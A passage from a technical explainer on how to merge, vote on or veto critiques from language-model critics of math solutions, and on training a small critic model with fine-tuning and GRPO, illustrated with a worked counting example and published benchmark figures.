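(cᵢ*, jᵢ*) ~ π(· | cᵢ, jᵢ, cᵢ′, jᵢ′, e₁, e₂).

The stars mark the merged critique and its verdict, and e₁ and e₂ are hand-written examples of the tone and format. The model is prompted to merge the texts "as if they were generated in one go", with pauses, transitions and second thoughts, and to avoid phrases such as "the original critique".

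For step 3 of the running example, the first critique checked that 20 + 12 = 32 and accepted the step. The second tried the method on the numbers from 1 to 15 and rejected it. The merged critique could read:

> Step 3 adds the 20 multiples of 3 to the 12 multiples of 5 and correctly gets 32. But this sum is not the number of integers divisible by 3 or 5. From 1 to 15, the same method gives 5 + 3 = 8, but only seven numbers qualify: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15. The method counts 15 twice because it is a multiple of both 3 and 5. Between 1 and 60, it also counts 30, 45 and 60 twice, so the right number is 32 − 4 = 28. Step 3 is therefore incorrect.

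Software then joins the step critiques in order and reads the first-error index off the last verdict, which gives 3 here.

### When the right verdict is already known

The formula leaves out the problem and the solution, so the merging model receives only what the two critiques repeat of them and can't check either critique against the originals. If both critiques had misread "3 or 5" as "3 and 5", nothing in the merging prompt would reveal the mistake.

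Yang and colleagues could do this because they had already picked a second critique whose verdict matched the human label. On the 1,303 steps where the two verdicts differed, the second was always right, so a model could have chosen correctly every time by adopting the second verdict. The merge therefore didn't test whether a model could settle an open disagreement. Yang and colleagues applied their filter before the merge, so an error in the merge could still have produced a wrong final verdict.

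The two verdicts agreed on the other 95% of steps, but the prompt still called for reflective, hesitant wording. Many merged critiques must therefore contain doubts that did not change the verdict. This may help explain why the critic trained on them sometimes writes that it is taking a different perspective and then repeats the same calculation.

*ScalePRM* is closer to ordinary use because it merges critiques without a label to guide the merge. One model critiques a whole solution, then checks its own critique for missed errors, wrongly flagged steps and bad reasoning. It then merges the two texts, choosing which corrections to accept. Models trained on the merged critiques scored 62.1 on ProcessBench, against 59.8 for models trained on single critiques. Models trained to give verdicts without reasons scored 65.8 with merging and 63.9 without it. These gains are modest, and majority voting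 did better. The gains suggest that merging helped the training data more than it hurt it, but they don't show how often the model resolved disagreements correctly.

### Sorting the objections first

Another way to settle disagreements is to break the critiques into separate objections and judge each one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues do this with the MultiCritique pipeline in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (2024). Four models (GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B) separately critique the same response. Each model writes one unit per flaw, giving the flaw's location, a description, the criterion it violates, its severity and a suggested correction.

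GPT-4 then reads all four critiques and sorts every unit into one of seven quality categories. Human annotators gave each category a penalty, with higher penalties for worse units. The invented examples below apply the categories to the running example.

| Category | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Step 3 counts four numbers twice; subtract 4 |
| No such flaw | 5 | Step 1 is wrong because there are 19 multiples of 3 |
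| Wrong criterion | 2 | The double counting, filed under "clarity" |
| Wrong severity | 1 | The double counting, called negligible |
| Wrong description | 4 | Step 3 is wrong because 20 + 12 is 31 |
| Wrong suggestion | 4 | Step 3 counts some numbers twice; subtract 3 |
| Unhelpful suggestion | 1 | Step 3 counts some numbers twice; add a sentence about the sum |

In a last call, GPT-4 writes the final critique. It keeps the good units, combines those that make the same point about the same sentence, and drops or repairs the faulty ones. If a unit identifies a real flaw but gives the wrong correction, GPT-4 can keep the criticism and fix the correction. It also adds a summary and a score from 1 to 10 for the whole response. Sentences without objections get no comment, so the final critique doesn't give a verdict on every step.

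The four critics don't see one another's work. In a preliminary study, Lan and colleagues found that models were easily swayed by other models' critiques, so a discussion could reduce four opinions to one or two.

They produced 32,100 merged critiques, covering three responses to each of 10,700 queries, at about $0.29 each. The material included essays, recipes and role play as well as mathematics and coding. To test the merging, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on the merged critiques and on each critic's own. GPT-4 rated the critiques from the model trained on merged data 5.17 out of 10, compared with 4.84 to 5.07 for the others. When other models revised mathematics and coding answers, 20.9% of the revisions passed using the merged-data model's critiques, compared with 17.5% to 19.0% using the others.

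The second comparison is more convincing. GPT-4 was one of the critics, did all the sorting and merging, and then rated the results, so the first comparison may partly reflect its own preferences. Both gains are small, and all the models are now old.

A later round of training also suggests that the sorting was unreliable. Lan and colleagues added up each critique's penalties to decide which of two critiques was better. They gave every merged critique a total of 0, which assumes that the merge left no flaws. Training on these pairs lowered the rating of the model's critiques from 5.71 to 4.84. After the researchers kept only the pairs in which the preferred critique also led to better revisions, training raised the rating to 6.07, so the penalties alone were apparently a poor guide to which critique was more useful.

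### Merging reviews in a tree

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Research for writing and checking long proofs. Several reviewers read the finished proof independently, and further model calls merge their reviews, combining criticisms that are the same and keeping those that differ in substance. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approved it. The final review ties each defect to a section or claim, and if one section misuses another, it cites both sections.

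The system merges in stages because a single call would struggle with too many long reviews at once. In the standard setting:

1. Sixteen reviews enter the tree.
2. Eight calls each draw five of the reviews at random and merge them.
3. Five calls each draw five of the eight results and merge those.
4. One last call merges the remaining five.

The random groups overlap, so the first round of merging uses each review 2.5 times on average. But some reviews may not be drawn at all. Each of the eight calls leaves out a given review with probability 11/16, so the chance that all eight leave it out is

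(11/16)⁸ ≈ 0.05.

If only one reviewer finds a fatal defect, there is about a 5% chance that no merging call receives the objection. Giving each review to at least one call would prevent this.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as its base model, the system proved 54.0% of the theorems in a research-level test, compared with 30.3% for the model alone. The system also explores strategies, splits proofs into sections and repairs them, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to how it merges reviews.

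The rule about fatal defects will also reject a sound proof if the merging calls can't refute a mistaken objection. Even a specific objection can be wrong, like the long critique in *DeepCritic* that rejected a true claim about y − 2 and y + 2.

### Rules for conflicting critiques

These systems suggest that a model merging critiques of a step should be given the problem and the solution. Yang and colleagues' version does not do this.

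- If the verdicts conflict, find the exact claim on which the critiques differ and check it. In the running example, the first critique never considers whether any number is on both lists, so its approval doesn't answer the objection. The prompt that Lin and colleagues use to combine proof strategies, before any proof is written, offers a useful standard here: the model must refute a serious objection with a specific mathematical reason, drop, weaken or repair the claim under attack, or carry the objection forward. A critic can't repair the solver's step, so it should either refute the objection or let it stand.
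- If the verdicts agree for different reasons, check each reason separately. Suppose one critique rejects step 3 for double counting and another because there are supposedly 19 multiples of 3. The verdict is right, but the merged critique should keep only the first reason. Two approvals can also clash. If one critique accepts step 3 because no number is on both lists, and another because the solver has already removed the shared numbers, they can't both be right (here both are wrong), and the step needs a fresh check.
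- If an objection is vague, turn it into a question. "The counting looks suspicious" could become "Which numbers, if any, does step 3 count twice?" If a recheck finds an answer, the objection becomes concrete. If it doesn't, the objection should stay on record as unresolved, but it shouldn't decide the verdict.
- If the merged text and its verdict disagree, go back to the step. Changing the verdict to fit the text, or the text to fit the verdict, could preserve the wrong one.

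Yang and colleagues' case study includes an example of the last problem. Their finished critic writes that a step misuses its pattern to reach a false remainder for 2⁸, but then marks the step correct. The objection is misplaced, because the solver states that remainder only in a later step. The step is still wrong, because its pattern fails at n = 0, so the critic's verdict is wrong and its written objection supports the right verdict for a false reason.

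One way to prevent such mismatches is to have software decide the final verdict instead of the writer. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the software applies fixed rules to the recorded checks. It marks a claim as refuted if any mandatory check fails, and as verified only if the claim has at least one check and every check holds. If some checks hold and the others couldn't be completed, the claim gets an intermediate status. The verdict then always follows from the recorded findings, though it will still be wrong if a finding is wrong.

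*Albilich* (2026), a system for mathematical research, separates the roles in a similar way. The model that writes up the results can't change whether a claim counts as proved or refuted, and a problem in an argument stays open until a designated verifier accepts the repair. The same rules applied to critiques would stop a merging model from dropping an unresolved objection.

### What rewriting can lose

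A merge can drop a correct objection because only one critic raised it. The closest evidence comes from peer review, where a meta-review combines several reviewers' reports. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), language models often write diluted compromises when reviewers fundamentally disagree, and are better at collecting opinions than at settling technical disputes. For step 3, such a compromise might be: "The addition is correct, though the solution could say more about numbers on both lists." This mentions both critiques and sounds fair, but it accepts a false count.

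Giving more weight to reviewers who seem reliable doesn't remove the danger. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), which uses such weights to write meta-reviews, states as a limitation that they could play down a minority opinion that points to an important flaw, but it doesn't measure this effect. Lin and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own system, where an unusual proof strategy may be lost among many versions of a common one.

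Merging apparent duplicates can also erase differences. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combines several reasoning chains by merging matching steps. When the system matched steps by similarity of wording alone, it merged some that made different claims, such as the same computation with different numbers. Accuracy was 67.5%, below the 68.9% from a simple vote on the answers. It rose to 69.9% when a language model checked the proposed matches. Objections can look just as similar as these reasoning steps. For example, "subtract 4 for the shared numbers" is right and "subtract 3 for the shared numbers" is wrong, but they differ by only one character.

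A merged critique can keep every objection and still lose the record of which critique each came from. The merged critique of step 3 reads as if one person had reconsidered the step. It doesn't show that one critique had accepted the step, or whether one critic or four had noticed the double counting. A solver who only wants the correction may not need this information, but it would help anyone who wants to judge how strong the evidence is or find out which critic tends to miss errors.

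*Viva La Vida* gives the clearest example of damage to such a record. Ten of its 36 proof reviews contained no mathematical judgment, because the verifier's output was unreadable or the call failed. The system stored all ten as refusals to approve, just like real rejections, and nothing alerted the operators. Since approval had to be unanimous, 10 of the 12 proofs that reached the verifiers could not have passed, whatever their quality.

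The same system also extracted results from reviews and saved them in a library for later use. Of the 93 lemmas it saved, 24 came from critiques of rejected proofs, with no note that they had been part of a refutation. In one of them, balancing two quantities "gives p = 4/9, not 5/8". This was originally a reviewer's correction of a faulty calculation, but in the library it looked like an established fact about the open problem. About 12% of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one such lemma, though the researchers didn't test whether this made later proofs worse.

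Keeping the original critiques beside the merged one would avoid most of these losses at little cost. For step 3, the record would need only a few lines:

| Source | Verdict | What it checked | Use in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critique | Correct | 20 + 12 = 32 | Sum confirmed; verdict overturned |
| Second critique | Incorrect | The method on the numbers from 1 to 15 | Objection and verdict kept |
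| Merged critique | Incorrect | Both | Final output |

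## Combining many verdicts by vote or by veto

Software can also combine critiques by counting their verdicts instead of merging their text. A critic checks the same step or solution several times, and a fixed rule turns the verdicts into one. A majority vote takes the verdict that most checks give. A veto rule rejects the work if any check reports an error. Huang and colleagues call checking with a veto "pessimistic verification".

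Suppose there are three critiques of step 3 of the running example. Two confirm that 20 + 12 = 32 and accept the step, while the third points out that 15 is on both lists and rejects it. A majority vote would accept the false count, but a veto would reject it. However, if one of three critiques of step 1 wrongly claimed that there are only 19 multiples of 3, a veto would reject a correct step that a majority vote would accept.

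### The arithmetic of three checks

Suppose that one check passes a sound solution with probability A and rejects a flawed one with probability D, without having to locate the error. If repeated checks are independent, a veto with n checks has

acceptance rate = Aⁿ, detection rate = 1 − (1 − D)ⁿ.

A majority vote of three needs at least two matching verdicts, which gives

acceptance rate = A³ + 3A²(1 − A), detection rate = D³ + 3D²(1 − D).

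Take a lenient critic with A = 0.9 and D = 0.3:

| Rule | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90.0% | 30.0% | 45 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 21.6% | 35 |
| Veto with three | 72.9% | 65.7% | 69 |

The vote makes this critic worse at finding errors. Each check misses a typical error 70% of the time, so two or more checks usually miss it and outvote any check that finds it. In general, a majority vote of independent checks raises any rate that is already above 50% and lowers any rate that is below 50%. A veto always raises the detection rate and lowers the acceptance rate, unless they are already at 0% or 100%.

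Which rule is better therefore depends on the critic. These are the balanced F1 scores for three invented critics:

| One check's acceptance and detection rates | One check | Majority of three | Veto with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 45 | 35 | 69 |
| 90% and 60% | 72 | 78 | 82 |
| 80% and 80% | 80 | 90 | 68 |

Both rules help the middle critic. The last critic already finds most errors, so a veto mainly adds false alarms.

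A veto can also use too many checks. For the lenient critic, balanced F1 peaks at 70 with four checks. With 12 checks it falls to 44, slightly below the score for a single check, because the system passes only 28% of sound solutions. A rule between the two extremes is to reject a solution that draws at least two objections in five checks. With this rule, the lenient critic accepts 92% of sound solutions and detects 47% of flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 62.

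Given 900 sound solutions and 100 flawed ones, the three-check veto would reject about 244 of the sound ones and 66 of the flawed ones, compared with 90 and 30 for one check by the lenient critic. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if a person reviews every rejection, but they are wasteful if the system discards rejected solutions without review.

### False alarms over many steps

If a critic wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its false alarms are independent, it passes about 67% of sound 20-step solutions when it checks each step once. If it checks each step three times and any single rejection vetoes the solution, all 60 checks must accept, and the pass rate falls to 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. A majority vote among the three checks cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.12% per step, so about 98% of sound solutions pass.

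False alarms also make errors harder to locate. Suppose another 20-step solution has its first error at step 10, and each check of that step finds the error 30% of the time. The system locates the first error only if it flags step 10 and passes the nine correct steps before it.

| Rule applied to each step | Sound solutions passed | First errors located | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 67% | 25% | 36 |
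| Majority of three | 98% | 21% | 35 |
| Veto with three | 30% | 38% | 33 |

The veto's large advantage has disappeared. The veto finds the error at step 10 more than twice as often, but it often stops earlier, at a correct step. A rule that works well for verdicts on whole solutions may therefore be a poor choice for step-level critique.

Real false alarms tend to cluster, as GPT-5's did on Hard2Verify, so a veto would usually pass more sound solutions than this calculation suggests.

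### When the checks aren't independent

Repeated checks by one model tend to find and miss the same errors. Suppose the lenient critic finds a quarter of errors 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. Its average detection rate is still 30%, but a three-check veto raises it to 45%, rather than the 66% expected if the checks were independent. In the extreme case, every check finds the same 30% of errors, and extra checks find no more.

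Overlap between checks limits how many flawed solutions a veto catches, but it also limits how many sound ones it rejects. If every check rejects the same 10% of sound solutions, the veto still accepts the other 90%, however many checks it uses.

The same reasoning explains how a majority vote can have almost no effect. Suppose a critic finds half of the errors 70% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 45%. A majority vote over three of its verdicts finds 78% of the first half and 10% of the second, for an average of 44%, because the gain on the first half and the loss on the second nearly cancel.

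### Sixteen votes against one merged critique

*ScalePRM* compares voting with writing, re-examining and merging critiques. The researchers wanted step labels for training PRMs without human labels or known answers. They took 8,000 mathematics problems, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check them. They tried these ways of producing one critique per solution:

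- Single check: the model critiques every step once.
- Critique and merge: the model critiques every step, looks for mistakes in its own critique, and merges the two texts.
- Outcome vote: the model critiques the solution 16 times. A majority decides whether the solution is correct, and the researchers pick a random critique with that final verdict.
- Step vote: the model again writes 16 critiques, but a majority decides each step. The researchers pick a random critique that agrees with the majority on every step.
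- Outcome vote, then merge: the model re-examines and revises the critique that the outcome vote selected.
- Reference-guided: the model critiques the solution once with the correct answer in view. This is a comparison with labelling that does use known answers.

The outcome vote and the step vote can disagree. Suppose three critiques reject a solution, but the first blames only step 1, the second only step 2 and the third only step 3. The outcome vote rejects the solution unanimously. The step vote passes every step, because at least two of the three critiques accept each one. No single critique accepts every step, so the step vote would have no text to select.

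Each method produced about 63,000 training examples after filtering. The researchers trained one set of PRMs to give only verdicts and another to write a reason before each verdict, then scored both sets on ProcessBench. The call counts below are for labelling one solution.

| Source of the training data | Calls | Balanced F1, verdicts only | Balanced F1, with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
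| Critique and merge | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome vote | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome vote, then merge | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Reference-guided | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

The step vote did best on both measures, but it used 16 calls, while critique and merge used three, so the comparison doesn't show that voting is better for the same number of calls. Merging gained 1.9 points for two extra calls in the verdict-only models, while the step vote gained 3.6 points for 15 extra calls. A vote of three would have been the fairest comparison with merging, but the researchers didn't include one.

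Merging after a vote had little value. It raised the outcome vote's score by 0.3 points for models that gave only verdicts and lowered it by 1.3 points for models that also wrote reasons. The vote may already have removed most of the mistakes that a second look would correct, leaving more good critiques to spoil than bad ones to repair.

The differences between the voting methods also vary by benchmark. Among the verdict-only models, the step vote beat the outcome vote by 3.7 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on Omni-MATH, but lost by 2.1 on OlympiadBench. Its average lead of 0.9 points is too small to be strong evidence that it is the better method.

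A model without the correct answer produced better training data than one with it. The researchers suggest that knowing the answer distracts the critic from the steps, so it passes flawed steps when a solution's final answer is right and rejects sound ones when it is wrong. This fits the problems Tang and colleagues found with reference-based critiques. However, ScalePRM's reference-guided method outscored critique and merge, even though it also used only one call.

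#### How accurate the votes were

These scores measure the trained PRMs, not the votes themselves. To test the votes more directly, the researchers labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the automatic labels. The step vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The vote corrected many mistakes, but the figures don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

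If each of the 16 verdicts had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, their vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote got 11% of steps wrong, so many of the same mistakes must have appeared in most of the critiques. More votes from the same model probably wouldn't remove those mistakes.

Voting helped even when the checker was the same model that wrote the solutions. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in both roles, the step vote raised the trained PRM's score from 61.8 to 65.1. Reference-guided labels gave 66.4, but that method used the larger checker and had the correct answers.

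### Vetoes on whole proofs

Huang and colleagues tested vetoes on whole proofs, where the critic only had to accept or reject. They used the rule in three forms:

- The simple form checks the whole proof n times.
- The vertical form splits the proof into pieces of at most k lines and checks each piece once, with the full proof in view.
- The progressive form checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It drops a proof after any round that finds an error.

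With n rounds, the progressive form makes at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

checks. Three rounds need up to seven. A proof with an obvious error may need only one, while a sound proof has to go through every round. A lower limit on the size of the pieces prevents the method from cutting short proofs into fragments.

The prompts also make the veto less severe by instructing each check to accept a proof, or a piece of one, if it contains only small, easily fixed slips, and to reject it only for a critical error. Without that instruction, one complaint about notation could be enough to reject a sound proof.

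On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, three progressive rounds raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 78.0 to 84.9. Its detection rate rose from about 68% (calculated from the published score) to 84.2%, while its acceptance rate fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, balanced F1 rose from 76.8 to 83.3.

The progressive form was also much cheaper than repeating the whole check 12 times:

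| Critic | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 78 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple veto, 12 checks | 87 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive veto, 3 rounds | 85 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Simple veto, 12 checks | 77 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive veto, 3 rounds | 79 | $0.0049 |

For GPT-5-mini, the progressive form came within two points of the simple one at a fifth of the cost. For the smaller Qwen model, the progressive form scored slightly higher at less than a third of the cost. Checking different parts of a proof closely seems to find errors that rereading the whole proof doesn't, or at least to find them sooner.

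The vertical form, which goes through the proof only once, improved as the pieces got smaller, but its benefit depended more on the test set. It also wastes effort by checking proofs with obvious mistakes as thoroughly as those with subtle ones, which the progressive form avoids.

GPT-5-mini accepted sound proofs 92.3% of the time on a single check. If its 12 checks were independent, only 38% of sound proofs would pass all of them, and balanced F1 couldn't exceed about 55. The measured score was 87, so the false alarms must have fallen largely on the same proofs. Huang and colleagues' review found that some of these alarms had caught real errors that the graders missed, and a real error is likely to draw objections repeatedly.

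Weaker models generally gained more from the progressive veto but also lost more of their acceptance rate. For the small Qwen model, most of that loss is real, because nearly all of its reviewed objections were nonsense.

### What more vetoes gain and lose

Barkallah and colleagues also measured how the results of a veto on Hard2Verify change as the number of runs grows from one to eight. An extra run can add objections but not remove them, so recall, the share of wrong steps found, can't fall. Precision, the share of rejected steps that are wrong, tends to fall as false alarms accumulate.

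Plotting precision against recall for one to eight runs gives a curve, and a user can choose a point on it. Someone checking a paper before publication might accept many false alarms to find one more error, while someone filtering training data might prefer fewer false alarms. Adding runs only moves a method along its curve. The block method, which checks self-contained pieces of a rewritten proof, had higher precision than one-pass judging at the same recall.

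Extra calls did not always help. Judging each original step in a separate call, with the full solution in view, at first raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors than judging all the steps together in one call. It took six runs combined by veto, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as the single call.

The researchers also tested the one-pass and block methods on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, with 109 known errors in total. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors and flagged several other places per paper. Some of those objections may be right, because the papers' authors might not have found or disclosed every mistake.

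In a smaller set of research-level proofs by AI systems, expert referees had identified 24 errors in 16 proofs. With GPT-5.5, one run of the one-pass check found 54% of the errors, and repeating it added almost nothing. The block method found 66% in one run and 71% after further runs, a gain of about one error. This suggests that repeated one-pass checks found much the same errors each time, though 24 errors are too few to establish a general pattern.

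#### Reviewing objections before they count

Barkallah and colleagues normally use another call to compare the objections from a block check with the original steps and decide which are real. When they had that call treat every objection as true, the results fell below those of the one-pass method. A veto is reliable only if the objections behind it are real, so DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses further checks to confirm that reported errors exist.

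The need for such a filter grows with the number of checks. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2's system runs 64 checks on each candidate proof. If 64 checks were independent and one rejection were enough to reject a proof, a critic that accepts a sound proof 99% of the time on each check would pass only about 53% of sound proofs.

### More samples or longer thinking

*Hard2Verify* compares majority voting with letting a model reason for longer before it judges the steps. Three models had low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 59.7 at low effort to 70.9 at high effort for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3% in relative terms to 85.8, which implies a low-effort score of about 76.

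The researchers then tried to match gpt-oss-20B's high-effort score by combining many low-effort samples. The model judged each response 32 times. They repeatedly drew between 4 and 16 of those judgments at random and took a majority vote on each step. Voting gave no meaningful improvement over a single sample, no matter how many judgments they drew.

Their explanation is that a critic has to check the steps of a solution in order, so more time on each step helps more than extra rushed judgments. That is plausible, but they tested only majority votes among low-effort samples from one model. The results don't show whether a vote among high-effort samples would help, or how a veto would have performed.

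Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the rule for combining verdicts matters. They found that GPT-5-mini's score improved more per token with simple or progressive vetoes than with longer thinking. On the IMO-GradingBench proofs, the simple veto kept improving as they added checks, while majority voting hardly changed, so they left voting out of their later experiments.

### Why voting worked in some tests and not in others

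Yang and colleagues got the opposite result. They had their trained critic and two other models check each solution eight times, then took each model's most common first-error index, which helped all three. The rates below are averages over their six test sets, first for one sample and then for the vote.

| Critic | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCritic-7B | 81.9% → 83.6% | 56.9% → 61.1% | 67.1 → 70.5 |
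| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.2% → 91.5% | 50.3% → 57.0% | 63.4 → 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% → 88.4% | 21.9% → 24.0% | 34.1 → 37.2 |

They generated the eight samples with a setting that makes output more varied than the setting for the single sample, so the comparison isn't exact. But the extra noise is more likely to hide a benefit from voting than to create one. Voting also helped in ScalePRM, improving both agreement with human labels and the trained PRMs. These two sets of positive results therefore need to be reconciled with those from Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, where voting made little or no difference.

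#### Detection below one half

One possible explanation is that a majority vote can't help if most checks miss the error. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B's combined score on Hard2Verify was 59.7, which means it caught fewer than half of the errors if it accepted more than 74% of correct steps. It probably did, since it accepted 93% at high effort, but this is an inference because the paper reports only the combined score at low effort.

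If low-effort acceptance was also about 93%, detection was about 44%. At those rates, a vote of 15 independent samples would lower balanced F1 to about 48, but in the experiment balanced F1 stayed near 60. Low average detection can therefore explain why voting didn't help, but not why it did so little harm. A mixture of errors that most samples find and errors that few samples find would explain both.

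The reason is less clear for IMO-GradingBench, because Huang and colleagues don't name the critic when they describe the voting test. If it was GPT-5-mini, a single check found about 68% of the flawed proofs, so low average detection isn't the reason. If it was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single check probably found less than half of them.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model located only 22% of the first errors in Yang and colleagues' tests, but voting slightly raised its detection rate on all six sets.

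#### Votes on different things

Part of the answer is probably that Yang and colleagues' critics vote on step numbers. Suppose eight checks give the indexes 3, 3, 3, −1, −1, 2, 4 and 5. Step 3 wins with three votes, though most checks gave other answers. In a yes-or-no vote on step 3 alone, three objections out of eight would lose. Voting on the index can help even when the right answer gets less than half of the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more.

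Voting can also help locate errors by removing scattered false alarms. A check that wrongly stops at step 2 never reaches the real error at step 3. If other checks don't repeat that mistake, step 3 is more likely to win the vote. This would raise both the acceptance and detection rates, and both rose for all three critics. Yang and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but it fits their results better than the simple calculation does.

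ScalePRM's step vote is harder to explain this way, since it and the Hard2Verify test both take a yes-or-no majority on each step. The difference may come from the kind of mistakes the checks made. ScalePRM's solutions came from a 14-billion-parameter model, and a single check agreed with the researchers on 76% of steps, so the vote may have had many random mistakes to correct. Hard2Verify's solutions came from much stronger models, and a low-effort check may miss their errors nearly every time.

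Difficulty alone doesn't explain the conflict, because voting helped DeepCritic-7B most on OlympiadBench (5.7 points) and least on the grade-school problems of MR-GSM8K (1.4 points). Rushed judgments don't fully explain it either, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes short, shallow critiques and still gained three points from voting.

The tests best fit the explanation that a vote removes a critic's occasional mistakes, while a veto catches errors in a solution that the critic finds only occasionally. None of the tests separates these effects directly. Someone choosing a rule could run a critic eight times on each of a few hundred labelled solutions and count the objections to each. If many flawed solutions draw only one or two correct objections, a veto could catch them and a majority vote would miss them. If many sound solutions draw one or two objections, a veto would reject them all.

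## Training a critic on merged critiques

Writing, re-examining and merging critiques takes at least three calls per step, so a ten-step solution needs at least 30. Yang and colleagues use this procedure only to produce training examples. They then train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to do the same work in a single reply that critiques the steps in order and ends with the first-error index. In the first stage of training, the model imitates about 4,500 merged critiques, each covering a whole solution. In the second stage, it writes its own critiques of other solutions and earns a reward whenever it gives the right index.

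### Fine-tuning on examples

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning changes those probabilities. For each example, the training software gives the model a problem P and a solution S, then adjusts the model's parameters so that the example critique C becomes more probable. Formally, it minimises

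−log p(C | P, S),

averaged over the examples. Yang and colleagues go through their examples three times in batches of 64, which comes to only about 210 adjustments.

The model's training target for each step is the merged critique. For step 3 of the running example, it would see that text but never the first and second critiques separately. After imitating enough merged critiques, the model should learn to re-examine its assessment as it writes a critique, without a separate prompt.

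Most of the training examples contain an error. Each critique stops at the first incorrect step, so the 4,100 incorrect steps in the data must come from 4,100 different solutions, leaving only about 400 correct ones. This imbalance could have trained the model to flag errors too often, but its average acceptance rate across six test sets fell only from 83.9% to 82.3%. The drop was larger on harder problems, from 86.4% to 76.7% on OlympiadBench.

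### Reinforcement learning on the error's location

In the second stage, the model learns from rewards for its own output instead of from examples. The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each solution, the critic writes a group of G critiques, in this case eight. Critique i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it ends with the right first-error index and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average:

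Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G.

Training makes a critique's tokens more probable if its A is positive and less probable if its A is negative. The standard version also divides A by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose three of eight critiques of the running example give the correct index, 3, and the other five give −1 or 4. The average reward is 3/8, so A is 0.625 for each correct critique and −0.375 for each wrong one. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, every A would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the solution. GRPO therefore trains the critic on errors that it finds only some of the time, so that it finds them more often.

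Papers often call GRPO "critic-free", using "critic" in a different sense from this section. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that an older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward. This model doesn't write critiques. GRPO replaces its predictions with the group's average reward.

The reward depends only on whether the critique gives the right index, and the same reward applies to every token in the critique. A critique that gives the right index for a false reason therefore gets the full reward. If a critique assesses steps 1 and 2 correctly but wrongly gives step 4 as the error, it gets no reward, and training makes its correct parts less probable along with the mistake.

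Yang and colleagues ran this stage separately on two datasets. The first has 40,700 solutions with human labels from PRM800K. The second has 14,200 solutions with labels estimated from continuations sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model they were training, so these labels needed neither people nor a stronger model. But both versions start from the fine-tuned critic, whose training examples came from a 72-billion-parameter model and were filtered using human labels. The version with automatic labels therefore still relies on human labelling, though much less of it.

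### Results from 2025

The table gives averages over Yang and colleagues' six test sets. The last column averages the six balanced F1 scores.

| Critic | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 83.9% | 21.9% | 34.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 82.3% | 40.6% | 54.1 |
| After reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 78.5% | 53.4% | 63.5 |
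| After reinforcement learning, human labels | 81.9% | 56.9% | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (wrote the examples) | 92.6% | 39.9% | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 44.5% | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.2% | 50.3% | 63.4 |

All of the improvement comes from finding more errors. In the version with human labels, the detection rate rises by 35 points, while the acceptance rate falls by two. The small critic performs much better than its 72B teacher but raises more than twice as many false alarms. On Omni-MATH, it rejects 29% of sound solutions, compared with 7.5% for the teacher.

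The most awkward comparison is with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same size and matches the version trained with automatic labels, despite having no special training as a critic. It learned from the reasoning chains of DeepSeek-R1, so general training in long reasoning seems to help about as much as training on 4,500 merged critiques and 14,200 automatically labelled solutions.

Human labels beat automatic ones by 3.6 points, but the human-labelled set is nearly three times as large and covers different problems. The gap is widest on the MATH part of ProcessBench (7.0 points) and the PRM800K test set (4.2), and almost zero on MR-GSM8K. PRM800K consists of solutions to MATH problems, so human labels helped most where the test resembled the training data.

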